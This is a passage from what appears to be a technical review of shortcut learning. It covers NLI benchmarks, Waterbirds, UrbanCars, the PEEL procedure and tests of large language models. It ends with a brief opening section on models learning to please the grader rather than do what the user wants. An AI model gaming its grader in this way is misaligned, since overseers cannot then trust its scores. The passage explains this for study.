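The middle five rows come from other papers, so small differences between them mean little. Bhargava and colleagues found a 15-point difference on HANS between two programs that trained the same model. The comparison between the first and last rows is more reliable because Korakakis and Vlachos ran both. On HANS, minimax weighting helped larger models less. BERT-base gained 10.2 points and RoBERTa-large gained 4.2. On PAWS, BERT-base and the larger models all gained 18 to 19 points. BERT-base rose from 36.0% to 53.7%, still below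 the 69% that always answering "no" would score on the Quora pairs.

The method begins with three epochs of ordinary training so that the main model learns the shortcuts. Results were worse when this stage was much shorter or longer. The weights are useful only after the model has learned the shortcuts and before it memorises the exceptions.

### Waterbirds and what each method must know

For images, the usual test of such methods is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They pasted photographs of birds onto pictures of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and a model can use the background as a shortcut because it matches the type of bird in 95% of the training pictures. Of the 4,795 training pictures, 3,498 show landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on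 water and only 56 waterbirds on land. The main measure is worst-group accuracy, a model's lowest accuracy across these four groups.

Sagawa and colleagues used the dataset to study GroupDRO, which minimises the average loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell_i(\theta),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training pictures in group $g$. A large network can defeat this by memorising every picture. Its loss is then near zero in all four groups, so GroupDRO has almost nothing left to correct. With standard settings, GroupDRO scored 76.9% on the worst group, compared with 60.0% for ordinary training. With a penalty on large parameters strong enough to prevent memorisation, GroupDRO rose to 84.6% and ordinary training fell to 21.3%. A network that cannot fit everything will give up the 56 rare pictures unless the objective protects them.

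GroupDRO needs a group label for every training picture. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by training an ordinary model briefly, collecting the training pictures it gets wrong, and training a second model with those pictures counted many times. On Waterbirds, the collected pictures included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. Waterbirds on land made up 19.1% of the collected pictures, compared with 1.2% of the training data.

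Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson found in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) that the network often needs only a small correction. An ordinary network scored 73.8% on the worst group of Waterbirds, but 93.7% when the same birds appeared on a plain grey background. Even a network trained without any exceptions went from 38.4% to 94%. Both networks could recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight in their final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore retrain only the last layer, using a small set of pictures in which all four groups are equally common.

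Retraining the last layer works only if that layer still receives the intended feature. Like Shah and colleagues, Kirichenko and colleagues used pictures that join a handwritten digit to a car or truck. When the digit always predicted the label, they could not accurately tell from the network's internal features whether a picture showed a car or a truck. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, report that networks sometimes discard important features before the last layer. They instead retrained a classifier on features from every layer, which improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

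In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) ran all three methods with the same network and optimiser, without tuning each separately. The table compares the resulting worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds with the tuned results from Liu and colleagues.

| Method | Group labels it needs | Liu and colleagues | Alavi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 72.6 | 74.1 |
| Just Train Twice | on validation pictures | 86.7 | 80.6 |
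| GroupDRO | on all training pictures | 91.4 | 86.3 |
| Last-layer retraining | on a small balanced set | – | 92.2 |

Just Train Twice still needs group labels on its validation set, the held-out pictures that researchers use to choose settings such as how long to train the first model. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, its score on the worst group fell from 86.7% to 62.5%, below the score for ordinary training in the table. Kirichenko and colleagues note that the other methods they reviewed also relied on validation data with many examples from the rare groups. These methods therefore get much of their information about the shortcut through the choice of settings.

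When a researcher picks a model by its score on a challenge set, that score is no longer independent evidence that the method works. Chance alone can make the chosen model look good. McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT runs averaged 28% on the non-entailed lexical overlap items in HANS, with a standard deviation of 12 points. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 20 such runs should get about 50% without any fix. A fair test of the chosen model requires a second challenge set that played no part in the choice.

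### Two shortcuts in one picture

Real photographs have many shortcuts, unlike Waterbirds, which has one. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars to test what happens with two. Each picture has a car in the centre, a background and an object to the car's right. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans, from "country" ones, such as trucks. The background and the object can each also be urban, such as an alley or a fire hydrant, or country, such as a forest road or a cow. In training, each matches the car's category 95% of the time, independently of the other. Both match it in 90.25% of the pictures, only one does in 9.5%, and neither does in 0.25%.

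Li and colleagues report how far accuracy falls when one or both clues mislead. The table lists the accuracies, in percent, calculated from these drops. The first column of numbers is the accuracy on pictures mixed in the same proportions as the training data.

| Method | Usual mix | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
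| GroupDRO with background labels | 96.0 | 91.8 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
| GroupDRO with object labels | 95.7 | 64.3 | 95.2 | 40.8 |
| GroupDRO with both | 91.6 | 80.7 | 88.0 | 75.2 |
| Just Train Twice, first model trained for 1 epoch | 95.9 | 87.8 | 82.6 | 55.8 |
| Just Train Twice, first model trained for 2 epochs | 94.6 | 71.3 | 89.3 | 42.5 |

When GroupDRO corrected for the background, accuracy on pictures with a misleading background rose by almost 10 points, but accuracy on pictures with a misleading object fell by 17. Correcting for the object had the reverse effect. Li and colleagues compare this to the arcade game Whac-A-Mole, in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

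Just Train Twice has the same problem, although it uses no labels for either shortcut in training. An ordinary network learns the background first. After one epoch, its answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation pictures and the object in 60.6%. After two, both figures were between 71% and 72%. The first model's mistakes after one epoch therefore come mostly from the background shortcut, while a second epoch shifts them towards the object. As a result, the final model did worse than an ordinarily trained one on pictures with a misleading object when the first model stopped after one epoch, and on pictures with a misleading background when it stopped after two.

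Li and colleagues found similar but weaker evidence in ImageNet, where many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When the researchers added a similar watermark to every test picture, the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. A network trained on pictures repainted to remove the texture shortcut gained 52 points on cartons. However, ImageNet has only 50 test pictures of cartons, so the 12-point difference between the networks amounts to six pictures, and the second network's overall accuracy fell less than the standard network's. CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures from the web, also gained 12 to 16 points on cartons, probably because its training data include watermarked cartons.

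Their own method handles several shortcuts by training a separate last layer for each kind of altered picture, plus a classifier that sets how much weight each layer gets. On UrbanCars, it scored at least 90% in every column of the table. It needs no group labels in training, but someone must list the shortcuts and know how to alter each one.

### Why the other shortcut gets worse

Alavi explains the Whac-A-Mole effect with a simple mathematical model of a classifier that adds up votes. Each input has a core feature, which the intended rule uses, and several shortcuts. Once the label is fixed, these features are independent of one another. If a feature points to the correct label with probability $p$ in training, its vote has the weight

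$$s = \ln \frac{p}{1-p},$$

which Alavi calls its salience. A feature that is right half the time has a salience of zero. Training on edited inputs in which a shortcut varies at random therefore removes its vote. Alavi calls such a shortcut *covered*.

Inputs fall into groups according to which shortcuts mislead, and in each group the core feature points to the correct label. The group's margin is

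$$M = s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\text{uncovered, helpful}} s_j - \sum_{\text{uncovered, misleading}} s_j,$$

and the classifier gets the group right if $M > 0$.

Suppose the core feature is right 80% of the time, one shortcut 75% and the other 90%. Their saliences are 1.39, 1.10 and 2.20, respectively. The table gives the margin of each group.

| Shortcuts that mislead | Nothing removed | Weaker removed | Stronger removed | Both removed |
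|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | +4.68 | +3.58 | +2.48 | +1.39 |
| Weaker only | +2.48 | +3.58 | +0.29 | +1.39 |
| Stronger only | +0.29 | −0.81 | +2.48 | +1.39 |
| Both | −1.91 | −0.81 | +0.29 | +1.39 |

At first, the classifier gets the third group right by a narrow margin, because the core feature and the weaker shortcut together outweigh the stronger shortcut. Removing the weaker shortcut lowers that margin from +0.29 to −0.81, so the classifier gets the third group wrong. The worst group's margin improves from −1.91 to −0.81 but is still negative, so the classifier now fails on two groups instead of one. Removing the stronger shortcut instead makes the classifier correct on every group, even though the weaker shortcut remains.

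In general, if shortcut $j$ was helping in a group that the classifier got right, removing $j$ makes the classifier fail on that group when $M \le s_j$. Removing a shortcut always raises the worst group's margin, because every shortcut not yet removed misleads in that group. The classifier gets all groups right once the core's salience exceeds the total salience of the remaining shortcuts. Removing the most salient shortcuts first achieves this with the fewest removals.

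The UrbanCars results roughly fit this explanation. A shortcut that is right 95% of the time has a salience of 2.94. When only the object is misleading, the background offsets it, so the prediction depends on the core feature. If the model doesn't use the background, the core feature has to outweigh the object's 2.94 by itself. The same calculation shows that GroupDRO with background labels did not completely remove the background shortcut. If it had, accuracy with a misleading object would be the same whether or not the background was also misleading, but it was 69.1% when only the object was misleading and 39.5% when both were.

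These formulas assume that every feature is sometimes wrong. For data without exceptions, Alavi derives the same rule, but with salience defined as the square of the feature's size. This agrees with what Puli and colleagues found when they made a shortcut ten times larger than the intended feature.

### Tests on real networks

Alavi tested the theory on pictures of cats and dogs with four added shortcuts: a corner patch, a tint, a border and a faint grating. Each shortcut predicted the correct label 95% of the time. Alavi trained networks with every combination of shortcuts removed and measured their accuracy on all 16 groups. Of the statistically significant changes in accuracy, 97.6% were in the direction the theory predicted.

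Removing all four shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy from 0.0% to 70.9%, but accuracy on data like the training data fell from 99.2% to 73.0%, because the network was poor at telling cats from dogs and had relied on the shortcuts for many of its correct answers. Further removals also lowered accuracy by 8.5 points on average in groups whose misleading shortcuts had all been removed already. The predicted change was zero, on the assumption that the core feature, the animal itself, always pointed to the right answer. In these pictures, however, the network often misread the animal and got the answer right only because of the remaining shortcuts.

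Alavi also tested whether a fix carries over to four more shortcuts. When Alavi removed only the original four, accuracy fell by 42.4 points on groups where only the new ones were misleading, so training the network to ignore four irrelevant cues had not taught it to ignore others in general.

The effect also appeared with photographs. Alavi added a watermark to Waterbirds that indicated the correct label 90% of the time, compared with 95% for the background. The table gives accuracy in percent.

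| Shortcuts removed | Only background misleads | Only watermark misleads | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 97.3 | 66.5 |
| Background | – | 93.5 | 93.4 |
| Watermark | 86.2 | – | 85.8 |
| Both | 98.5 | 98.1 | 98.0 |

The losses are 4 to 6 points, much smaller than on UrbanCars. *MiMu* (2025) also compares a background shortcut with a watermark on part of ImageNet, and finds that networks rely much more on the background. Adding the watermark to the training data made them rely on the background less, so one shortcut can reduce reliance on another as well as increase it.

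### When an edit changes the answer

A program that edits out a shortcut must leave everything that determines the label unchanged. Often one model makes the edits and another, the validator, accepts or rejects them. If the editor turns a landbird into a waterbird but keeps the label "landbird", and the validator accepts the picture, the network learns from it that the bird's appearance predicts the label poorly. Incomplete counterfactual edits can also make a model give too little weight to features that do determine the label.

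Suppose that a share $\delta$ of the accepted edits reverse the core feature in this way. A core feature that was right with probability $p$ is now right with probability

$$p_\delta = p(1-\delta) + (1-p)\delta,$$

so its salience falls. Let $R$ be the total salience of the remaining shortcuts and $\sigma(R) = 1/(1+e^{-R})$. The classifier still gets every group right as long as

$$\delta < \delta^* = \frac{p - \sigma(R)}{2p-1}.$$

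In the earlier example, removing only the stronger shortcut leaves $R = 1.10$ and $\sigma(R) = 0.75$, so the tolerance is $(0.80 - 0.75)/0.60$, or about 8.3%. At that rate of bad edits, the core feature is right only 75% of the time, as often as the remaining shortcut. Removing both shortcuts raises the tolerance to 50%. Bad edits therefore do the most damage when some shortcuts remain that the model can use instead of the core feature.

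Unequal classes lower the tolerance further, because the classifier also learns to favour the more common label. On Waterbirds with the watermark, Alavi predicted a tolerance of 10% with only the background removed and 50% with both the background and watermark removed, but neither prediction held. After seeing the results, Alavi derived a correction for the small share of waterbirds. It gives tolerances of 3% and 21%, close to where accuracy collapsed. With only the background removed, a bad-edit rate of 5% cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%.

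If the training data contain no exceptions to the remaining shortcuts, a single bad edit can make a classifier rely on them. A classifier that must fit every example has to fit the bad one too, and it can do so by ignoring the core and following the shortcuts. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, one bad edit reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. Penalising large parameters or stopping training early reduces the risk. On the cat and dog pictures, the decline was gradual, from 73.3% with no bad edits to 54.7% with 30% bad edits.

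### Finding shortcuts in the model's mistakes

Alavi turned the theory into a procedure called PEEL, short for Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn. One version looks for candidate shortcuts in the model's own mistakes:

1. For each class, collect held-out pictures that the model gets wrong or barely right, and training pictures that it gets right most confidently.
2. Have a vision–language model caption both sets, and look for concepts that are more common in one than in the other.
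3. Have a language model turn these differences into hypotheses about the setting, discarding any that describe the object itself.
4. Edit each suspected feature and measure how much the model's confidence changes, compared with irrelevant edits.
5. Check a sample of accepted edits for changes to the object, and drop any kind of edit that fails too often.
6. Retrain the model with the remaining edits, then repeat until the search finds nothing new.

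On Waterbirds, 93% of the landbirds in the first set had a water background, compared with none of the landbirds the model was most confident about. The procedure needs no group labels, but Lin and colleagues' proof that training data alone cannot identify a shortcut still applies to it. The language model adds the missing information by separating what belongs to the object from what belongs to the setting.

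The fourth step measures changes in confidence because a shortcut can influence a model without changing any answers by itself. When the cat and dog pictures had eight shortcuts, altering one rarely changed an answer because the other seven outweighed it. A test that counted changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while the confidence test found all eight.

The choice of irrelevant edits used as a baseline also matters. Alavi first used slight changes in brightness and blur, but these were too mild, and the test wrongly confirmed a shortcut for 10 of 30 harmless swaps, such as replacing one water background with another. Alavi fixed this by making harmless swaps of the same kind the baseline. This change was made after seeing the results, but it did not alter which edits the procedure finally used.

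The table compares worst-group accuracy in percent. In CelebA, the task is to predict hair colour, and the shortcut is gender. In Spawrious, shown in two versions, the task is to predict a dog's breed, and the shortcut is the location.

| Method | Waterbirds with watermark | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA | Spawrious, version 1 | Spawrious, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.5 | 74.1 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 55.1 | 34.1 |
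| Just Train Twice | 83.1 | 80.6 | 71.2 | 49.8 | 53.7 | 26.6 |
| GroupDRO | 85.6 | 86.3 | 80.5 | 87.6 | 80.1 | 40.2 |
| Last-layer retraining | 89.6 | 92.2 | 86.9 | 89.9 | 71.9 | 44.1 |
| PEEL, exact edits | 98.0 | 93.5 | 94.1 | – | – | – |
| PEEL, generated edits | 78.9 | 80.0 | 72.0 | 42.8 | 73.2 | 46.5 |

With exact edits, PEEL did better than every method that used group labels. Its 93.5% on Waterbirds is also higher than the 91.4% that Liu and colleagues report for tuned GroupDRO. But exact edits are possible only because researchers assembled these pictures from separate layers. The language model also chose the edit for each hypothesis from a short list, such as swapping the background or removing the watermark, so the experiment tests whether the procedure can select the right edit but not whether it can invent one.

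Generated edits are closer to what a developer could use on ordinary photographs, but they worked much less well. They improved on ordinary training in five of the six columns and gave the best result in one, but usually fell short of the methods that used group labels. The editor failed to change the shortcut more often than it damaged the object. In the datasets where Alavi could check, only 14% to 43% of the accepted test edits changed the type of background, while at most 0.3% of the training edits damaged the object. On CelebA, two of the three runs ended with no usable edits. The third used edits involving beards and sports stadiums, which made the model worse.

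Alavi also tried the procedure on NLI, training on MNLI and testing on HANS with 12 kinds of automatic rewrite. The model scored 59.0% with ordinary training, 62.8% with rewrites chosen based on its mistakes, and 64.7% with all 12 kinds. The search had found only differences in style, so using all the rewrites worked better than choosing them based on the model's mistakes.

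## Whether broad training has removed shortcuts from large language models

The repairs described above all worked on models trained for one task with one main dataset. Today's large language models learn from far more varied text, and most users describe a task in a prompt instead of finetuning the model on it. BERT learned something about sentence structure from the few hundred counterexamples in MNLI, and a model trained on much of the web has probably been trained on many more. This broad training might have removed the old shortcuts without anyone targeting them.

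### HANS without finetuning

In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (June 2025), GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI when prompted without examples. BERT, finetuned on MNLI in the same study, scored 52% on HANS and answered "entailment" for 94.7% of the items.

Results split by label are more useful than an overall score. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports them for eight models, using a collection of tests called Shortcut Suite. The table shows four of these models, prompted without examples, with results averaged over the three HANS heuristics. The last row comes from *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), which is about training with little data, so its score may reflect some finetuning as well as pretraining. All figures are percentages.

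| Model | Date of study | Entailed | Not entailed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | October 2024 | 98.2 | 16.3 | 57.3 |
| Mistral-7B | October 2024 | 53.5 | 82.0 | 67.8 |
| Gemini-Pro | October 2024 | 82.6 | 64.5 | 73.6 |
| GPT-4 | October 2024 | 96.4 | 84.5 | 90.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | September 2026 | 98.9 | 42.3 | 70.6 |

LLaMA2-Chat-13B behaved much like BERT, with a gap of 82 points between the two labels. Mistral-7B had the opposite bias and rejected almost half of the valid hypotheses. Its average is close to Llama 3.1 8B's, although the two models made mostly opposite mistakes.

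GPT-4 did much better, with a gap of 12 points. It got every non-entailed lexical overlap item right, including the kind of passive sentence that BERT failed on in all 100 of McCoy and colleagues' runs. It was weaker where the hypothesis is an unbroken piece of the premise, scoring 73.5% on non-entailed subsequence items and 80.0% on non-entailed constituent items. The lexical overlap heuristic, the crudest of the three, therefore seems to have disappeared by GPT-4, while traces of the other two remained.

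All of these models came out in 2024 or earlier, so Bowman's warning about citing old failures as current limits applies. The scores can't show how the leading models of late 2026 would do.

Even for GPT-4o, a higher HANS score did not always mean better reasoning. When the prompt also included an Abstract Meaning Representation, a diagram-like description of meaning, for each sentence, GPT-4o's HANS score rose from 82% to 87% but its MNLI score fell from 91% to 75%. The descriptions exaggerated small differences in wording, which made GPT-4o answer "not entailment" more often. This helps on HANS, where the non-entailed examples are the hard ones, but hurts on ordinary pairs.

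### The rest of Shortcut Suite

Yuan and colleagues also altered 3,000 MNLI pairs in ways that should not change the label. They added a phrase such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis, inserted repeated phrases such as "and red is red" at various positions, or rewrote the premise in the style of the Bible. GPT-4 scored 85.6% on the original pairs, 54.3% with the added negation, 67.4% with the repeated phrases and 70.0% with the Bible-style premises.

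GPT-4 lost 31 points on negation, as many as RoBERTa lost on the similar stress test in 2020. Liu and colleagues had traced RoBERTa's failure to the lack of such sentences in MNLI, but nobody had finetuned GPT-4 on MNLI for this test, so a gap in that dataset can't be the whole explanation. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its negation score only to 58.3%, or to 67.3% when the prompt also contained worked examples.

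Examples in the prompt could also worsen performance. With three ordinary MNLI examples, LLaMA2-Chat-70B judged almost every HANS hypothesis to be entailed and scored below 4% on each non-entailed part, compared with 35% to 54% without examples. Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts when they don't reason step by step. Their results only partly support this, because without examples the 70-billion-parameter model did far better than the 13-billion-parameter one on two of the three non-entailed parts, and GPT-4 did better than either.

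More recent tests alter the wording of a question but keep its answer. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) introduced typos, changed spacing, paraphrased questions and added irrelevant material in six multiple-choice benchmarks. It recorded the largest drop in score from each kind of edit and averaged it over the benchmarks. Changes to individual words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by up to 6.5 points and that of GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, by up to 9.3. Paraphrases lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points but GPT-5's by 5.7. Step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from three kinds of word-level edit only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

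These losses are much smaller than GPT-4's on Shortcut Suite, but the edits and tasks are different, so the comparison is weak evidence of progress. A typo can also make a question harder to read without exposing any shortcut. Because each model answered each version only once, some of the changes are probably random variation between runs.

### Tests that may be in the training data

HANS has been public since 2019, along with its labels, its templates and papers explaining how it works. Developers train language models on large collections of web text, which may include any of this. A model could therefore score highly by recalling the labels of particular pairs, or by recognising the format and treating a high-overlap hypothesis as probably designed to mislead. It could also score highly because it learned from the explanations why "if the actor slept" does not mean that the actor slept,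 which would be real learning.

Exposure to a test normally raises a model's score, so a low score is still informative. A high score shows that the model can handle the sentence types in the test, but shows much less about unpublished sentences. Checking for exposure is difficult because most developers keep their training data private.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, searched a public collection used to train OLMo 2, an open language model, for exact 13-word sequences from two benchmarks, MNLI and Adversarial NLI (ANLI). They found text from the premise for 21% of MNLI items and for more than 70% of items in the first two rounds of ANLI, which use Wikipedia passages. They found matches for only 1% to 4% of long hypotheses. So the training data contained many of the source texts but few exact copies of the test items, though the search would have missed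 paraphrases.

Indirect checks for memorisation can mislead. The researchers hid one word in each item and asked another model, Qwen3.8-27B, to guess it. On tasks with two sentences, the model recovered the exact word 43% to 70% of the time, but most of those words also appeared in the other sentence, so the model could copy them. When the hidden word appeared nowhere else in the item, the model recovered it 23% to 35% of the time and did about as well on ANLI as on MNLI.

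### Deleting nouns and verbs

The main experiment, from November 2026, deletes every noun or every verb from an NLI pair. People find many of the resulting pairs difficult or impossible to label, so a model that still answers correctly may be remembering the item or using a shortcut that survives the deletion. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis gave such pairs to eight language models and to finetuned models such as RoBERTa, then measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained:

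$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{deleted}} - c}{s_{\text{full}} - c},$$

where $s_{\text{full}}$ and $s_{\text{deleted}}$ are the accuracies before and after the deletion and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing. With three labels, a model that falls from 90% to 70% keeps $(70 - 33.3)/(90 - 33.3)$, or about 65%, of its advantage.

Deleting words can also push a model towards one answer. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of MNLI items, compared with 52% on the full text. To correct for this, the researchers took the model's score $z_{ia}$ for each answer $a$ to item $i$ and subtracted that answer's average score over all items with the same kind of deletion:

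$$\hat{y}_i = \arg\max_a \,(z_{ia} - \bar{z}_a).$$

This correction removes a constant preference for one answer without using the correct labels. DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 22% of its advantage on MNLI by raw accuracy and 49% after the correction, so much of the apparent loss was a shift towards one answer. The table shows the percentage of the advantage that seven of the models kept. The correction needs the model's answer scores, which were unavailable for Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7, so their figures are uncorrected and may be too low.

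| Model | MNLI without nouns | ANLI without nouns | MNLI without verbs | ANLI without verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, finetuned | 72 | 24 | 81 | 66 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 79 | 49 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 74 | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 71 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 64 | 58 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | 50 | 47 |
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 43 | 38 | 60 | 68 |

With nouns removed, every model that answered directly kept 36% to 72% of its advantage on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. This contrast probably comes from the datasets, since the much smaller RoBERTa shows it as well as the language models. The contrast is much weaker when verbs are removed. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept similar shares on both datasets, but it answered only 400 items from each.

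### Shortcuts or memory

If memorization explained the accuracy that models retain on MNLI, accuracy should fall less on items whose text appears in the training data than on other items. The researchers tested this with 80 comparisons on open models. Only seven showed a statistically clear difference, some in each direction, and about four would be expected by chance.

The researchers separated easy items from hard ones with a hypothesis-only classifier, as Gururangan and colleagues had done. When they removed nouns, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on the easy MNLI items than on the hard ones. When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removed words such as "not" and "never", it lost more on the easy items. The smaller OLMo 3 model and Qwen3.8-27B showed the same reversal. This reversal would be expected if the models had been using those small words as shortcuts to the label. But GPT-4o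 lost 9.2 points more on the easy items when nouns were removed, and the other commercially hosted models showed no consistent effect on MNLI.

The most direct test used 368 new items that none of the tested models could have memorised. The premises came from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses, following either MNLI's instructions and examples or instructions to avoid its known clues, and volunteers checked the labels. When nouns were removed, all eight tested models kept more of their advantage on the MNLI-style items (50% to 75%) than on the items written to avoid clues (37% to 57%). When only nouns and verbs were left, all seven models tested kept more of their advantage on the items written to avoid clues.

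This is good evidence that the clues affect current models even when the models cannot have memorized the items. The size of the effect is less certain, because the two sets also differ in other ways, such as the length of the hypotheses. If the items without clues express more of their meaning through nouns and verbs, some of the reversal would happen even if the models used no shortcut.

A model may also use a clue only when it has no better information, as Srikanth and Rudinger argued about partial-input baselines. All eight language models scored between 93% and 98% on the complete versions of the new clue-free items, so they could evidently draw these inferences without the usual clues, although the items were easier than MNLI.

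Accuracy can also stay high after a deletion for a legitimate reason. On yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark, models kept 64% to 89% of their advantage when the evidence passage was removed. A classifier trained on the questions alone did no better than always giving the most common answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore think the models had mostly learned the biomedical facts already.

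### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

The newest models do very well on single attempts at questions that their predecessors got wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 simple questions, 316 of which include an image. They form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names, word order or layout but need the same skill. For a question to qualify, at least one model from a panel had to fail it at least once in four attempts, and at least three of four people had to solve the original. The researchers published 112 questions and kept the other 432 private, which limits contamination.

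They tested 18 models, 16 of which came out after they had finished collecting questions. Each model answered every question six times. The five best answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The stricter measure is the probability of getting all four questions in a family right on four tries each. If a model gets a question right $c_j$ times out of six, this is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}.$$

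One wrong answer among the 24 lowers a family's score from 1 to 1/3. By this measure, the five best models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on this measure.

Much of this drop comes from requiring all 16 answers to be right. A model that failed at random 3% of the time would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time. The best models did much better because their errors were concentrated in a few questions.

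People might not score perfectly by this standard either. Without a calculator or other tools, individual raters answered 90.8% of the final original questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent and the variants equally hard, they would get all four questions in a family right about 68% of the time, even with one try at each. Nobody tested people on the variants, so the gap between single tries and consistent success is not evidence that only models have this weakness.

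Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Extra reasoning helped little with images. Cutting Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low reduced its consistent score by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic questions but by only 3 on visual ones. Claude Fable 5.2, which was also one of the models tested, classified the errors. A second model assigned the same cause in 84% of cases and found almost the same share of visual errors.

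### Whether inconsistency is a sign of a shortcut

A shortcut is a rule, so it should produce the same wrong answer wherever it conflicts with the task. On HANS, McCoy and colleagues could predict which items a model would fail and which answer it would give. A model that gets the same question right on some tries and wrong on others fits this pattern less well. It might be balancing two rules of similar strength, as models did with distance and the constraint in the car-wash question, or it might just make occasional slips. In Humanity's First Exam, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions with such mixed results.

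The other half came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, often while solving the rest of the family. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had only one question that caused trouble. Different models also tended to fail the same question in a family. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 wrong attempts, compared with 11 for the other three questions combined. A shared shortcut could cause this, but so could an image that is hard to see. Since the researchers did not build the questions around particular shortcuts, the scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

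*HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, treats failures shared by many models as evidence of a common limit in ability. All the models it tested failed the same 61.8% of its counting questions. But shared failures can also come from shared training data. The four models in the original HANS experiment failed the same items, and three of them recovered after training on similar sentence pairs.

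The content of the wrong answers is better evidence. When models failed questions in Humanity's First Exam, 40% of their answers were off by one or had a single wrong element, and 16% involved an error about a partly hidden object, such as a key in a bunch. Limited perception explains such errors well. In another 8%, however, the model either gave the standard solution to a well-known puzzle although the question had changed a key detail, or accepted a false premise. Giving the standard solution is a shortcut in the strict sense, because it solves the original puzzle but not the altered one. The questions are not a random sample of what people ask, so the 8% figure can't be used to estimate how often models take such shortcuts in ordinary use.

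### Editing the input instead of the model

The method in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, from October 2026, corrects for a known shortcut without retraining. It averages the model's answers over one edited copy of the input for each value the shortcut can take:

$$f(x) = \sum_{s} w_s\, M(\tau(x, s)).$$

Here $\tau(x,s)$ is the input edited so that the shortcut has the value $s$, $M$ is the model's predicted probability for one label, and the weights $w_s$ add up to 1. Two inputs that differ only in the shortcut produce the same set of edited copies, so they get the same answer if the weights are fixed.

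In one task, a model judges whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct, and the shortcut is a remark by the user, such as "I think this solution is incorrect". Under the method, the model judges the same solution three times, each time with a different remark. In the other task, the model decides whether a biography describes an attorney or a paralegal, and the shortcut is the person's gender. The researchers finetuned six models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on data in which the shortcut strongly predicted the label, then tested them on data with the opposite relation.

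The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), averaged over the six models. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random example with the label above a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The averaged answers weight every copy equally. The finetuned models in the table learned to predict only the label.

| Task | Model | Ordinary answers | Averaged answers | Finetuned on balanced data |
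|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | finetuned | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| Mathematics | not finetuned | 0.113 | 0.609 | – |
| Occupation | finetuned | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| Occupation | not finetuned | 0.762 | 0.792 | – |

On biographies, averaging worked as well as finetuning on data without the shortcut. On mathematics, it removed most of the damage but worked less well than that finetuning. Models with no finetuning scored only 0.113 on mathematics, so their broad training had left them highly dependent on the user's opinion. Averaging raised this score to 0.609, which is still not far above chance, because removing the user's remark does not make a model better at checking the mathematics.

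## When the shortcut is pleasing the grader

The shortcuts described so far rely on clues in the input, such as repeated words or a user's remark. A model that learns from scores can also learn a shortcut based on the training itself, which is to give whatever answer the grader scores highly. If the grader is good, this shortcut leads to the same answers throughout training as the intended rule of doing what the user wants. A test that uses the same kind of grader can't distinguish the two either.

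### Learning from a reward

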